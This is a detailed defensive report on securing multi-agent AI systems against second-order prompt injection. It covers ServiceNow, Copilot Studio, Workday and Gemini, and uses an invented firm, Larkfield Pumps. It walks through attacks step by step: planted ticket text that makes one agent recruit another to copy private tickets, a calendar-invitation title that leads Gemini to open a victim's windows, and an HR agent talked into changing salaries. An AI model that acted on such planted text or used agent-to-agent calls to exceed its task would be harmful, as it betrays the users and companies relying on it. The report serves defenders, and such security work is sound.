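OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks, published a top ten for AI agents on December 9, 2025, drawing on more than 100 experts. Many companies will be asked to show that they have covered it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) summarizes the categories, which don't include second-order injection as a separate entry. One attack can fall under several of them: agent goal hijack when the reading agent accepts the planted text, tool misuse when the recruited agent acts, and identity and privilege abuse if it acts under a stronger account.

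The category that sounds closest, insecure inter-agent communication, could mislead a defender. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate it with spoofed messages between agents, but in a second-order injection the recruited agent receives a genuine message from a legitimate agent. LatticeFlow AI's adaptation of the list, *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, includes digital signatures among the controls for this category. A signature would confirm that the Ticket Sorter sent the request, but it would not show that a customer's text had prompted it. The same control also calls for checking whether a message's goal has been manipulated, which is closer to what defending against this attack requires.

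The list is therefore better for checking a finished graph than for finding routes. A defender can label each route with its categories and then ask why some categories have no routes. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) is a better starting point for the mapping, because it applies OWASP's earlier catalog of agent threats to systems where several agents work together.

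### Retiring agents and repeating the exercise

Deleting an agent is often the easiest fix. Removing one of Larkfield's ten agents cuts the possible calls from 90 to 72. The dangerous combinations fall from 16 to 12 if that agent is the Refund Agent, but stay at 16 if it is the Stock Checker.

ServiceNow's AI Control Tower labels active agents "dormant" if nobody has used them for more than 90 days, and AppOmni recommends reviewing the list of dormant agents and then deactivating or deleting them. The list is a good start, but it measures only use, so it won't flag an agent that staff use every day for lookups and that also has an editing tool nobody needs. Unused tools should also be removed. The review should include agents that came with the platform, such as the Record Management agent.

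The graph goes out of date quickly. In the ADK repository, a second route appeared within days of the first discovery. ServiceNow's releases change the default models and add new agents. A company should rebuild the graph after every platform release and whenever someone adds an agent, a tool, a trigger or a public form. AppOmni recommends requiring approval before a new agent goes live, and the approval review is a good time to check what routes the agent would add.

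Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* argues that a threat model kept as a document is out of date as soon as it is written, and proposes rerunning the analysis automatically whenever the code changes. The post promotes a tool its author helped build, but the point about stale documents is sound. A code scan will still miss settings that administrators change on the platform, such as team membership. Exporting those settings on a schedule and comparing each new graph with the last would catch both kinds of change. If Larkfield's marketing staff added an agent to the shared channel to read public product reviews, the comparison would show one new reader and four new combinations of field and tool.

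## Choosing whose permissions an agent uses

Every tool on the graph runs under an account, and that account's permissions limit what a planted request can do once it reaches the tool. An agent usually gets its permissions from the person who invoked it, a fixed identity of its own, credentials that its builder saved, or a token that covers one task.

Whose permissions an agent uses determines how much an attacker can do with planted text, and whether the attacker can do more when one agent calls another. None of the options keeps planted text out of a prompt.

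### Four sources of permissions

With on-behalf-of authorization, an agent has only the invoking user's permissions, so employees can't use it to open files they couldn't open themselves. If it calls a second agent, that agent normally acts for the same user, so it adds tools but no permissions. An attacker can use planted text to do anything the user is permitted to do with the tools the request can reach, which may be very little if the user is a clerk but is almost everything if the user is an administrator.

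An agent with a fixed identity has the same permissions whoever invokes it. If another agent invokes it, those permissions may be broader or narrower than the invoking agent's. For an agent that reads outside text, a narrow fixed identity is often safer than the user's permissions. If a ticket sorter's account can only read tickets and set their category, it gains no permissions when an administrator uses it. This is close to the rule David C relays, of matching a model's privileges to the author of the text. A broad fixed identity has the opposite effect, because anyone whose text reaches the agent can use its permissions.

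An agent that starts on a schedule needs a fixed identity because it has no user to act for. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amanda Grady, a vice president at ServiceNow, as saying that a fully autonomous agent needs its own identity and permissions. But with a fixed identity, the record of who made the request can be lost. Surapani and colleagues find this in the agent services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where the system at the end of the chain receives the agent's identity but not what a person had delegated to the agent.

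The third option is for the builder to save a key or login in the agent's tools, as with the support mailbox in the Connected Agents case. A second agent then acts with the builder's access, and anyone who plants text that reaches it can use that access too. Surapani and colleagues point out that a service checks only whether the caller has the static key, so it can't distinguish the intended agent's call from an injected one. Companies also tend to revoke such keys by hand and irregularly. This option has little to recommend it for an agent that outside text can reach. If a tool has to send from a shared mailbox, an account that can do only that will work just as well.

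A task token permits a few operations for a short time. Before calling a second agent, the first should obtain a new token that allows no more than the subtask requires, so that an agent with permission to summarize invoices can't pass on a right to pay them. Planted text can then trigger only operations the task already allows, though these can still do harm, since a token for updating tickets also permits a bad update. Surapani and colleagues note that an ordinary permission such as `email.send` specifies neither the purpose nor the recipient. They also warn that a manipulated prompt can lead a system to request a broader token than the user intended. Ordinary code should therefore set the token's limits before the agent reads any outside text.

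| Source of permissions | What a second agent uses | What planted text can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Invoking user | The same user's permissions, with more tools | Anything that user may do with a reachable tool |
| Fixed identity | Its own permissions, wider or narrower | The permissions of each agent it reaches |
| Builder's credentials | Whatever access its builder saved | The builder's access, whoever is using the agent |
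| Task token | A new token, which should be narrower | Any action the task already permits |

### Passing a user's authority through two agents

The last option needs a way to exchange one token for another. Most business software uses OAuth for this kind of access. An authorization server issues a program an access token, which specifies what the program may do, and the program presents it instead of the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade a token it has received for one that suits the next service.

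Suppose Larkfield Pumps, the invented company from the previous section, used token exchange. An administrator asks the Ticket Sorter to process a ticket, and the Ticket Sorter calls the Record Editor, which changes the ticket database.

1. The administrator signs in, and the Ticket Sorter receives a token that represents the administrator.
2. The Ticket Sorter sends the authorization server two tokens. The *subject token* identifies the person it is working for, and the *actor token* identifies the Ticket Sorter itself. It also names the service it wants to call, here the Record Editor, and the permissions it wants, known as the scope.
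3. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's policy. The administrator's token may contain a field called `may_act`, which names a party that is allowed to act for the administrator.
4. The server issues a new token for use with the Record Editor. Its subject is still the administrator, and a field called `act` names the Ticket Sorter as the current actor.
5. The Ticket Sorter calls the Record Editor with this token.
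6. The Record Editor makes an exchange of its own, presenting the token it received as the subject token and its own identity as the actor.
7. The server issues a token for the ticket database. The Record Editor is now the current actor, and the Ticket Sorter moves one level down as a prior actor.

Stripped of its technical fields, the final token looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "administrator",
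  "aud": "ticket-database",
  "scope": "tickets.read tickets.write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "record-editor",
    "act": { "sub": "ticket-sorter" }
  }
}
```

The token sent to the database identifies the administrator the request is made for (`sub`), the Record Editor making it, and the Ticket Sorter that acted earlier. This is delegation, in which each agent keeps a separate identity. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the program sends only a subject token when it requests a new one. The new token makes the request look as if it came directly from the administrator, so an investigator can't tell from it that an agent was involved.

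Several protections are optional. The server decides whether to include the actors. A new token may have a narrower scope than the old one, but Jones and colleagues don't require it. Cancelling the first token doesn't automatically cancel the second, so the Record Editor could keep working after a company detects an injection and revokes the administrator's token. Short lifetimes reduce this problem, and the token in one of the standard's examples expires after 60 seconds.

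An agent should also request a token for one service at a time. If it lists several services and several permissions in one request, it requests every permission at every service. For example, an agent that requests read and write permissions for the ticket and personnel databases together also requests the right to change personnel records, even if it only needs to read them.

### What a valid token leaves open

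Jones and colleagues state that a service must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and that prior actors are "informational only". So although the token includes the Ticket Sorter's name, the standard doesn't let the ticket database refuse a change on the grounds that the request passed through an agent that reads customers' text.

The authorization server has more options. It could issue the Ticket Sorter a token that permits only reading and categorizing, and never widen that token in later exchanges. The Record Editor then could not get write access for a request that came through the Ticket Sorter, however many agents were in between. But legitimate handovers from the Ticket Sorter to the Record Editor would also fail.

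Without such a policy, token exchange would not stop the two-ticket attack, because every field in the token would be true. The administrator did start the task, the Ticket Sorter did call the Record Editor, and the server did approve both steps. No field would identify the customer who wrote the planted text that steered the task, because the customer never held a token.

Surapani and colleagues explain this with two graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it on, and the provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. They argue that a system should consult both whenever an agent calls a tool, because the provenance graph determines whether the content behind an action is allowed to cause it. Token exchange covers only the delegation graph, so checking provenance requires a different mechanism, one that tracks the influence of text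 rather than the identity of callers.

A token can also remain valid after the task has ended or the user has changed the instructions. Surapani and colleagues note that a call that is appropriate as a task's first step may not be as its fiftieth. They recommend counting uses and checking the state of the task as well as the expiry time. Their paper reviews 89 sources but tests none of these measures. They describe narrowing authority at every handover as a design intuition that a few early sources share, not a settled consensus.

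### Current work at the IETF and NIST

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is working on agents mainly by extending existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), applies such standards to agents and defines no new protocol. The draft's writers work for companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. By September 2026 the IETF's working group on identities for running software had adopted the draft, which continues under the name AIMS. It treats an agent as software with delegated authority. Surapani and colleagues report that it stresses keeping the user's context available for authorization and audit.

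Other drafts address the weak record of prior actors. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the current standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a path across several exchanges. The draft proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the path a token discloses. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe actors across different kinds of token.

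These proposals would make the record of a chain of agents harder to falsify and easier to investigate, but it would still list only the parties that handled a token. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) comes closer to what a defender needs because it proposes audit records that link a user's intent to the delegation, the authorization and the resulting action. An investigator could then notice that an administrator had asked for a ticket to be categorized but the agents had edited a different field. All three proposals are early drafts, so a company can't yet buy a product on the assumption that they will become standards.

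The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened its own project in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) took comments until April 2 on how to identify, authorize and audit agents, and on controls to prevent and mitigate prompt injection, which work on identity often leaves to others. In subsequent blog posts by NIST staff, Fisher (2026) argues for a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026) discusses design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published in late October. Neither post is a standard that an auditor can check a deployment against.

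### ServiceNow's dynamic users, AI users and access lists

ServiceNow customers already choose between two of the four options. An agent that runs as a *dynamic user* takes the identity of whoever or whatever invoked it. An agent that runs as an *AI user* has a dedicated account with fixed roles. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* recommends the dynamic user, which is the default, unless a specific need justifies an AI user, for example when the agent needs more privileges than the person using it has. Running as an AI user lets such an agent work even when someone with few privileges invokes it, which also makes it valuable to an attacker.

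An agent's ACL controls who may invoke it. It doesn't limit what the agent does afterwards, although ServiceNow warns that customers often assume it does. An ACL made in AI Agent Studio can admit anyone who holds at least one of the listed roles, every logged-in user, or the public. When an agent runs as an AI user with powerful roles, the ACL is therefore the main barrier to other people using those roles, so an auditor should check these agents for broad ACLs first.

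New instances that start on the Australia release deny access to any agent or workflow that has no ACL of its own. Older instances don't get this protection when they upgrade, so an administrator has to opt in.

A run fails unless the invoking user, or the AI user where there is one, satisfies the ACL of every agent and tool assigned to the workflow, even those the run doesn't need. Administrators may be tempted to fix a failing workflow the easy way, by widening the strictest ACL, but that may be the one protecting the most dangerous agent.

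The third control is role masking, which ServiceNow's newer documentation calls role filtering. It applies only to dynamic users. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that masking became mandatory in December 2025 with version 6.0 of the agents application. That was within weeks of AppOmni publishing the ticket attack. Builders must now choose a list of roles, but Chen doesn't mention any rule against including a powerful role. Chen also recommends reviewing the access settings of existing agents, so agents built before the change may not have a suitable mask.

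### The six-step order

ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* explains the order in which the platform applies these controls when a workflow assigns a job to an agent:

1. It checks the workflow's ACL against the invoking user's roles.
2. If the workflow runs as a dynamic user and has a mask, it keeps only the user's roles that are also in the mask.
3. It checks the agent's ACL against the roles that remain, or against the roles of the workflow's AI user if it has one.
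4. It applies the agent's mask to the remaining roles. If the agent runs as an AI user, it gets all the roles of that account instead.
5. It checks the tool's ACL, if the tool has one, against the agent's roles.
6. If the tool is a skill (a packaged generative AI function) with its own mask, it narrows the roles once more.

For a workflow and an agent that both run as dynamic users, steps 2 and 4 amount to a simple formula:

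effective roles = user's roles ∩ workflow mask ∩ agent mask

The symbol ∩ means "the roles that appear in both". A missing mask removes no roles, so its term drops out of the formula. Each mask can only take roles away, so no combination of masks gives an agent a role that the user lacks.

The exception is step 4, where an AI user's roles replace everything that came before, including the workflow's mask. An agent that runs as an AI user with the admin role therefore has that role even when a masked workflow calls it.

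The final step applies only to skills. For any other tool, such as one that updates records directly, the agent's mask is the last chance to remove a role. Removing a role may make no difference to a script tool that uses ServiceNow's ordinary function for reading and writing records in server scripts, because that function doesn't enforce record permissions. Chen recommends that script tools use `GlideRecordSecure`, which enforces them.

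### The two-ticket attack with a mask

In Costello's test, both agents acted with an administrator's permissions. Suppose the same request now runs through a masked workflow, with these simplified roles:

- User's roles = {admin, incident_handler, ticket_reader, hr_reader}
- Workflow mask = {admin, incident_handler, ticket_reader}
- Record-editing agent's mask = {incident_handler}

The workflow mask removes `hr_reader`. The agent's mask then removes `admin` and `ticket_reader`, leaving {incident_handler}. If the tools enforce record permissions, the attacker's possible results change as follows:

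| What the planted text requests | Without masks | With {incident_handler} only |
|---|---|---|
| Give the attacker the admin role | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Copy a personnel record into the attacker's ticket | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Copy a ticket that only administrators can open | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Copy a ticket that any incident handler can open | Succeeds | Still succeeds |
| Email a ticket's text to an outsider | Succeeds | Succeeds if sending mail needs no other role |

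The mask is worth using just to keep the attacker from becoming an administrator. It should exclude `admin` and any other role that can assign roles or create accounts.

The fourth row shows the original attack in most help desks, where technicians can open one another's tickets. The agent commits the theft by reading one ticket and editing another. It also has to read and edit tickets to handle incidents, so a mask that prevented the theft would stop the agent from doing its job. Masks work on roles, so they can't distinguish a theft from a proper edit, which depends on which two tickets the agent combines and who can read the result.

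### Whether the recruiter's mask limits the recruited agent

The reading agent in the attack needs fewer roles than the record editor, so a careful builder might give it a mask of {ticket_reader} and expect that limit to apply to anything it asks another agent to do. The outcome of the attack would depend on whether the limit does apply to those requests.

If the recruiter's mask carries over, the recruited agent's roles are the user's roles ∩ the workflow mask ∩ {ticket_reader} ∩ {incident_handler}. The last two sets have no role in common, so the agent has no roles and the edit fails. If the mask doesn't carry over, the recruited agent has {incident_handler} and the edit succeeds.

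ServiceNow's documentation doesn't settle the question. The six steps run from a workflow to an agent to a tool, and Chen likewise describes roles passing from a workflow to its agents and skills, but neither covers one agent calling another. According to ServiceNow, a dynamic user can take on the identity of a "parent agent", among other things. That could mean the parent's reduced set of roles, or only the underlying user account with all its roles. It is also unclear whether a reading agent counts as the parent when the Orchestrator finds the recruited agent for it.

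Until ServiceNow clarifies this, it is safest to assume that the recruiter's mask doesn't carry over and to give every reachable agent a narrow mask of its own. A customer can find out with a test on a non-production instance:

1. Give the reading agent a mask without the role for editing tickets, and the record editor a mask with it.
2. As an administrator, invoke the record editor directly and confirm that it can make a harmless edit.
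3. Ask the reading agent for the same edit, so that it has to recruit the record editor.

If the third step succeeds, the recruiter's mask doesn't limit the recruited agent. If it fails, the customer still has to find out why, because the reading agent may not have found the other agent. ServiceNow says administrators can see whether an ACL or a mask caused a failure. The test is worth repeating with the record editor set to run as an AI user. Step 4 suggests no mask would apply in that case.

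### Workday's two modes

Workday, whose software handles personnel and payroll records, makes a similar division. Its *Agent Security*, updated in October 2026, describes a *delegate mode*, in which an agent acts for a user, and an *ambient mode*, in which it acts as itself on a schedule or after an event. In delegate mode, the agent can do only what both the user's permissions and its own enabled skills allow. This works like a ServiceNow mask, except that the agent is limited to a list of jobs it may do instead of roles it may hold. In ambient mode, only the agent's permissions apply.

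In delegate mode, Workday's audit log lists the agent under "By User" and the employee under "On Behalf Of User", which is clearer than a log that shows a single account. In ambient mode, only the agent appears. Neither entry identifies who wrote the text that the agent read. Access tokens in delegate mode last up to 60 minutes for Workday's own agents and four hours for outside ones, and customers can't currently shorten the four-hour period.

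The policy that controls who may invoke an agent doesn't apply in ambient mode, because no user invokes the agent. An ambient agent that processes text from job applicants, for example, would therefore depend almost entirely on narrow permissions for protection. Like ServiceNow, Workday doesn't explain how permissions combine when one agent calls another.

### ServiceNow's salary test

ServiceNow saw the effect of excess permissions in an internal security test in 2025, when its staff talked an agent meant for routine HR requests into changing employees' salaries. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) relays this account, which Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer, gave to Analytics India Magazine.

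According to Cross, the agent had access to a function that could write to the salary database, and nothing prevented it from using that function when prompted in the right way. Cross doesn't attribute this detail to Casey. Prompting can't create a permission, so the agent must already have been able to write to the database. The article's summary, however, gives the impression that an attacker can manipulate an agent with read access into writing.

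Cross doesn't specify whose permissions the agent was using. If the tester was an ordinary employee and the agent had only that employee's permissions, the salary change should have failed. It succeeded, so either the agent had wider access than the tester, the tester was allowed to edit salaries, or the function skipped the permission check. Removing the function would have prevented the change in all three cases, while an on-behalf-of setting would have prevented it only in the first.

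The description includes no second agent or stored text, so this was not a second-order injection. It gives no success rate. The case is still useful evidence that a well-resourced vendor can give a harmless-looking agent a dangerous function without noticing. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever someone adds a tool to an agent, because the agent can then do more even though its account stays the same.

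### Assigning identities at Larkfield

Larkfield's ten agents don't all need the same arrangement. The Ticket Sorter should have a fixed identity that can read tickets and set their category, because it would otherwise run with the much broader permissions of the administrators who use it. The Record Editor can keep using the invoking user's permissions, with a mask that leaves only the incident-handling role. On the scale from the previous section, that lowers the permissions score for the route that starts with a customer's ticket from 2 to 1, and the total from 7 to 6. The reduction is small because the agent can still copy one ordinary ticket into another.

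The Mail Agent has a powerful service account, although it only needs to send mail from one address. A narrower account would lower the score of the most dangerous route, which starts at the public web form, from 8 to 6. The Mail Agent could no longer look up records for a stranger, but it could still send out anything the Lead Scorer passed to it.

A task token suits the Refund Agent best. When a clerk approves a return, ordinary code could issue a single-use token for that order, with a maximum refund amount. If planted text in an email then led the agent to request a refund on a different order, the payment system would reject the request.

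## Setting boundaries between orchestrator and worker agents

Even with narrow permissions, Larkfield's Record Editor can copy one ordinary ticket into another when a different agent requests it. A defender therefore also has to control which agents can send it requests and what text they can include.

### What passes between an orchestrator and its workers

Suppose an administrator at Larkfield asks the chat assistant to process a ticket. The orchestrator compares the request with short descriptions of the available agents and picks the Ticket Sorter. It sends the Ticket Sorter a task description, possibly with the conversation so far. The Ticket Sorter reads the ticket and returns output, which the orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. The request, agent descriptions, task description, conversation, ticket, and output can all carry planted text.

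Injected instructions usually reach the orchestrator through the worker's output. If the Ticket Sorter quotes or summarizes the ticket, the customer's words enter the orchestrator's prompt. Output includes requests for help as well as finished answers. In the two-ticket attack on Now Assist, the second agent became involved because the reading agent needed help.

The orchestrator may then write the attacker's request into the next worker's task description. The request can look like ordinary work because the orchestrator has reworded it. A filter on the Record Editor's input would find only a routine request to update a ticket.

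Conversation history can carry the planted text unchanged. If the orchestrator passes on the whole conversation, including the Ticket Sorter's output, the next worker reads the customer's exact words, even when its task is unrelated to that ticket.

Agent descriptions are easier to overlook. Copilot Studio uses an agent's description to decide when to call it, and Microsoft advises makers to write more specific descriptions where agents overlap. Someone who can edit a description could attract tasks meant for another agent, or insert instructions that the orchestrator reads while choosing. Copilot Studio limits this a little because the maker who connects an agent keeps a local copy of its description, which doesn't change when the agent's owner edits the original.

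### Why a worker treats the request as legitimate

A worker that ignored its orchestrator would be useless, so developers train models to cooperate. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, gives a Claude orchestrator the role of operator or user toward its subagents. Claude should treat messages from an operator, normally the company that built the product, like those of a fairly trusted manager. It should follow instructions without being given a reason if a legitimate business could plausibly have one. Potentially harmful instructions need more context, but a request to paste some text into a ticket is unlikely to seem harmful.

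Anthropic wants the orchestrator to treat a subagent's output as information, not as instructions. Models therefore have the best chance of rejecting a planted request while it still looks like part of a ticket or report, because once the orchestrator accepts it, the next worker receives it with the orchestrator's authority. This is a training goal, and Ye and colleagues found that a model can still mistake the role of a piece of text.

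Software standards can build in the same assumption. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a standard for calls between agents, assigns each message the role "user" or "agent". Messages from the calling agent have the role "user", even when no person wrote them.

### Invitation Is All You Need

Researchers got around two sensible boundaries in Google's Gemini assistants. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes a design in which an orchestrator plans the work and starts separate agents for the calendar, email, smart-home devices and other services. Only the orchestrator could start an agent. Each agent's context was private, and the orchestrator received only the agent's output.

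One of their attacks ran as follows:

1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with planted text in its title.
2. The victim asks the assistant about upcoming events. The orchestrator starts the calendar agent, which returns the list of events, including that title.
3. The planted text is now in the orchestrator's context. It tells the assistant to wait until the user types an everyday word such as "thanks".
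4. The victim thanks the assistant, and the orchestrator starts the smart-home agent, which opens the windows.

Both boundaries held, since the calendar agent neither started the smart-home agent nor shared its private context. It only reported an event's title, which was its job, but that was enough to influence the orchestrator's next choice. A limit of one agent per turn would not have stopped this attack, because the calendar agent had finished in an earlier turn.

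Nassi and colleagues analyzed 14 outcomes, most of which they demonstrated on their own accounts, and rated 73% of them as high to critical risk, though their individual ratings give 10 of 14, or 71%. They rated opening the windows as critical, and turning on the boiler or the lights as high. The ratings combine the possible harm with the likelihood of an attack. That likelihood was high because an attacker needed little more than a laptop and the victim's email address.

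They estimate that five countermeasures together would lower the window attack to medium risk, but the estimate is fragile. It depends on the average of six scores for how easy the attack would be. The scores total 7, so the average is about 1.17, just under the 1.2 threshold at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely". One more point would return the attack to high risk. Two of the five countermeasures, private contexts and a ban on agents starting one another, also closely resemble protections the assistant already had when the attacks worked.

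The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google responded by requiring confirmation for sensitive actions, handling suspicious links more strictly and using classifiers to detect injected instructions. It says it tested these defenses by rerunning the original scenarios and many variations. It calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded videos of them. None of the changes Google lists restricts the form of an agent's output, so confirmation is probably the most important protection against the window attack.

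### Six boundaries and the two-ticket attack

The table applies six possible boundaries to Costello's attack, in which a ticket-reading agent recruited a record-editing agent to copy a private ticket into the attacker's own ticket. AppOmni recommends small teams of agents but doesn't report testing them, so the results in the table are inferences from how the attack works.

| Boundary | Effect on the two-ticket attack | Main cost |
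|---|---|---|
| Small teams by task | Stops it if the reader and the editor are in different teams, otherwise limits it | Requests that need several teams |
| Discovery off for powerful agents | Stops it unless a workflow already connects the two | Useful calls fail too |
| Fixed list of permitted calls | Stops it if the list leaves out this pair | Someone has to maintain the list |
| Passing only the explicit task | Does nothing | Workers lose context |
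| Typed replies | Stops it if they also cover requests for help | The orchestrator loses detail |
| Separate accounts for agents | Does nothing | More accounts to manage |

### Small teams by task

AppOmni advises splitting agents into separate teams, each with only the agents needed for a specific task. If the record editor in the two-ticket attack had been in another team, the Orchestrator would have found no agent to make the change.

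Separating agents that read from agents that edit is harder when a task needs both. A team that resolves incidents has to read and update tickets, so a planted request can still reach an agent that can edit them. AppOmni acknowledges that separation doesn't remove all the risk, because a successful attack can still use whatever the team's agents can do. But the attacker can't reach agents that assign roles or send email if those are in other teams.

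Separating the teams makes requests that cross them less convenient. An administrator who wants to sort a ticket and then email the customer has to use two channels, or the company has to put a mail agent in both teams. Each copy is another powerful agent to configure and review. Sharing one agent between teams takes less work but can reconnect them, as the Policy Finder did at Larkfield.

### Discovery off for agents with powerful tools

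A company can also keep its teams as they are and hide the dangerous agents from the others. On Now Assist, an administrator can make the record editor undiscoverable. On Copilot Studio, a maker can turn off the setting that lets other agents connect. This stops the two-ticket attack unless someone has built a workflow that passes work from the ticket reader to the record editor.

Turning off discovery for an agent is probably the quickest of the six changes to make, and it suits an agent that people mostly use directly. But it blocks every agent that relies on discovery, including those with a good reason to call. Staff may re-enable discovery the first time a useful task fails. The setting also applies to one agent at a time, so whoever publishes a new agent with powerful tools has to remember to change it.

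### Fixed lists of who may call whom

A call list is more precise. It specifies which agents may call which others, such as a returns agent that may call the Refund Agent, and ordinary code refuses all other calls. The list shouldn't be in a prompt, where planted text could contradict it. The attack stops if the ticket reader may not call the record editor, but it can still work if the company allows that call for a legitimate purpose.

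Copilot Studio offers part of this, since makers choose which agents their own agent can call. The called agent's owner has only the connection switch and sharing settings. ServiceNow's ACLs refer to people's roles, so they don't work as a list of calling agents.

In the Gemini case, the orchestrator started every agent, so a call list would have contained entries such as "the orchestrator may call the smart-home agent" and would not have stopped the window attack. In a system like this, the rule has to depend on whose output the orchestrator has read. Nassi and colleagues suggest a policy that prevents the assistant from launching other agents after a tool has brought in outside data. The planted text can take effect later, so the rule has to apply for as long as that data stays in the conversation.

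A stricter method fixes the sequence of calls before any agent reads outside text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts an older security property, *control-flow integrity*, to systems of agents. A system has this property if it can call tools only according to a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. CaMeL, a design for single agents, achieves this by having a model write a short program before it sees any outside text and having the agent follow that program.

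In a help desk, a ticket could affect which branch of such a program runs, such as one that notifies the workshop if the ticket is about hardware. The ticket could not add a step that copies a different ticket, so the two-ticket attack would fail. An attacker could still influence the data in an existing step, such as the wording of an email.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* counts tool and environment descriptions as trusted, so the guarantee depends on keeping outsiders from writing them. Both methods also make the system less flexible. Someone has to approve each new pair of agents, and a plan written before anyone reads the ticket can't cover every problem the ticket might describe.

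### Passing only the explicit task

If a maker turns off conversation history in Copilot Studio, the called agent receives only the task the main agent assigns. This keeps it from reading text planted in the conversation and from receiving private details it doesn't need. Turning off history doesn't affect the two-ticket attack, because the explicit task in that attack is what the attacker wants done.

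Withholding the conversation from a worker could even remove a clue. A record editor that sees the whole conversation might notice that the administrator asked only for a category, but an editor that receives only an instruction to update a ticket has nothing to compare it with. In one compromise, ordinary code attaches the user's original message, word for word, and leaves out everything the agents have read since. The worker can then compare the task with the user's request, though its model may still judge wrongly.

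Without the history, the worker can't interpret a follow-up such as "do the same for the other one". The orchestrator has to state the full request each time, and may leave out something the worker needs.

### Replies restricted to typed fields

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a quarantined agent, which reads outside text but has no control over actions, and a privileged agent, which chooses the actions without ever seeing that text. The quarantined agent doesn't have to reply in sentences.

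The quarantined agent can return only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the designer has vetted. None of these can contain a written instruction. The design also limits how many values a reply can hold, because a long series of numbers could encode a message.

One of their examples is a shopping agent that has to consider customer reviews, which may contain planted text. The quarantined agent turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. At worst, planted text can make these scores misleading. Jacob and colleagues report that injections stopped working entirely against this agent and two other simplified test agents, which scheduled meetings and fixed software bugs. Their definition of injection excludes false information, so a seller could still fool the shopping agent with fake praise.

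Larkfield could limit its Ticket Sorter to returning a category from a fixed list and a priority from 1 to 4. Planted text could then give a ticket the wrong priority, but the output could not contain a request for another ticket's contents. To stop the two-ticket attack, the restriction must cover requests for help as well as final answers. If the Ticket Sorter can still describe in its own words what help it needs, the attack can work as before.

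The choice of fields also matters. Suppose the reply includes the number of a related ticket, and a later step copies the notes from that ticket into the current one. An attacker could get the Ticket Sorter to return the number of a private ticket. The reply would have the right format, and the company's workflow would then copy the private notes into the current ticket, where the attacker could read them.

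The main drawback is that the orchestrator loses any detail that doesn't fit a field. "Hardware, priority 2" is enough to assign a ticket but not to plan an unusual repair. People can still get a written summary through Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which the software stores the summary under a label and the privileged model can have it displayed or sent without reading it.

An injection can still alter that hidden text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes text planted in a calendar that changes the content of an outgoing email. In a formal example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the injection can't add tool calls, but the quarantined model quotes private notes in a reply that the plan then sends. The same could happen at Larkfield if an approved workflow posted the Ticket Sorter's summary where the customer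 could read it. The Ticket Sorter should be able to open only the ticket it is working on, so that it has no other ticket to quote.

### Separate accounts for agents

In Google's ADK repository, a public agent posted comments from an ordinary user account with a trusted role, and a script accepted them as commands. To prevent this, a company can give each agent an account marked as automated and have its scripts refuse commands from those accounts. The same rule is useful in chat channels, shared mailboxes, and anywhere else the sender's identity determines whether a message is treated as a command.

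Separate accounts don't protect against the two-ticket attack, because no step in it depends on mistaking an agent for a person. They also require the company to store and renew more credentials, and any useful automation that relied on agents triggering each other through comments will stop working until someone sets up an explicit connection.

### Calls between companies over A2A

A company can set these boundaries for its own agents, but not for a partner's. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is an open standard for calls between agents from different companies and platforms. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* lists ServiceNow, Salesforce and Microsoft among the protocol's supporters. An agent that accepts A2A calls publishes an *agent card*, which gives its address, skills and login requirements. The calling agent reads the card and then sends that agent a message.

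A2A relies on the usual security methods of web services. According to Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, the receiver must check the caller's credentials on every request. The credentials travel in the web request's headers, not in the message. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, set exact rules for signing agent cards, so a caller can check that nobody has altered one. Ghumare stresses in *A2A v1.0* (2026) that the caller still has to decide whether to trust the organization that signed the card.

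The receiving agent decides what an authenticated caller may do, but the protocol gives it little information for that decision. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that a request has no field naming the skill it wants to use. A card can state which permissions each skill needs, but the receiving agent has to infer the skill from free text. An access rule based on an operation's name therefore can't be applied until the agent calls a tool.

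Suppose a customer's ticket leads a Larkfield agent to ask a delivery company's agent to redirect a pump to another address. The delivery company checks Larkfield's credentials, which are genuine, but A2A doesn't show that a customer's text prompted the request. The company should therefore treat the text of every incoming call as outside text, even from a trusted partner, and set firm limits on what Larkfield's agents can change.

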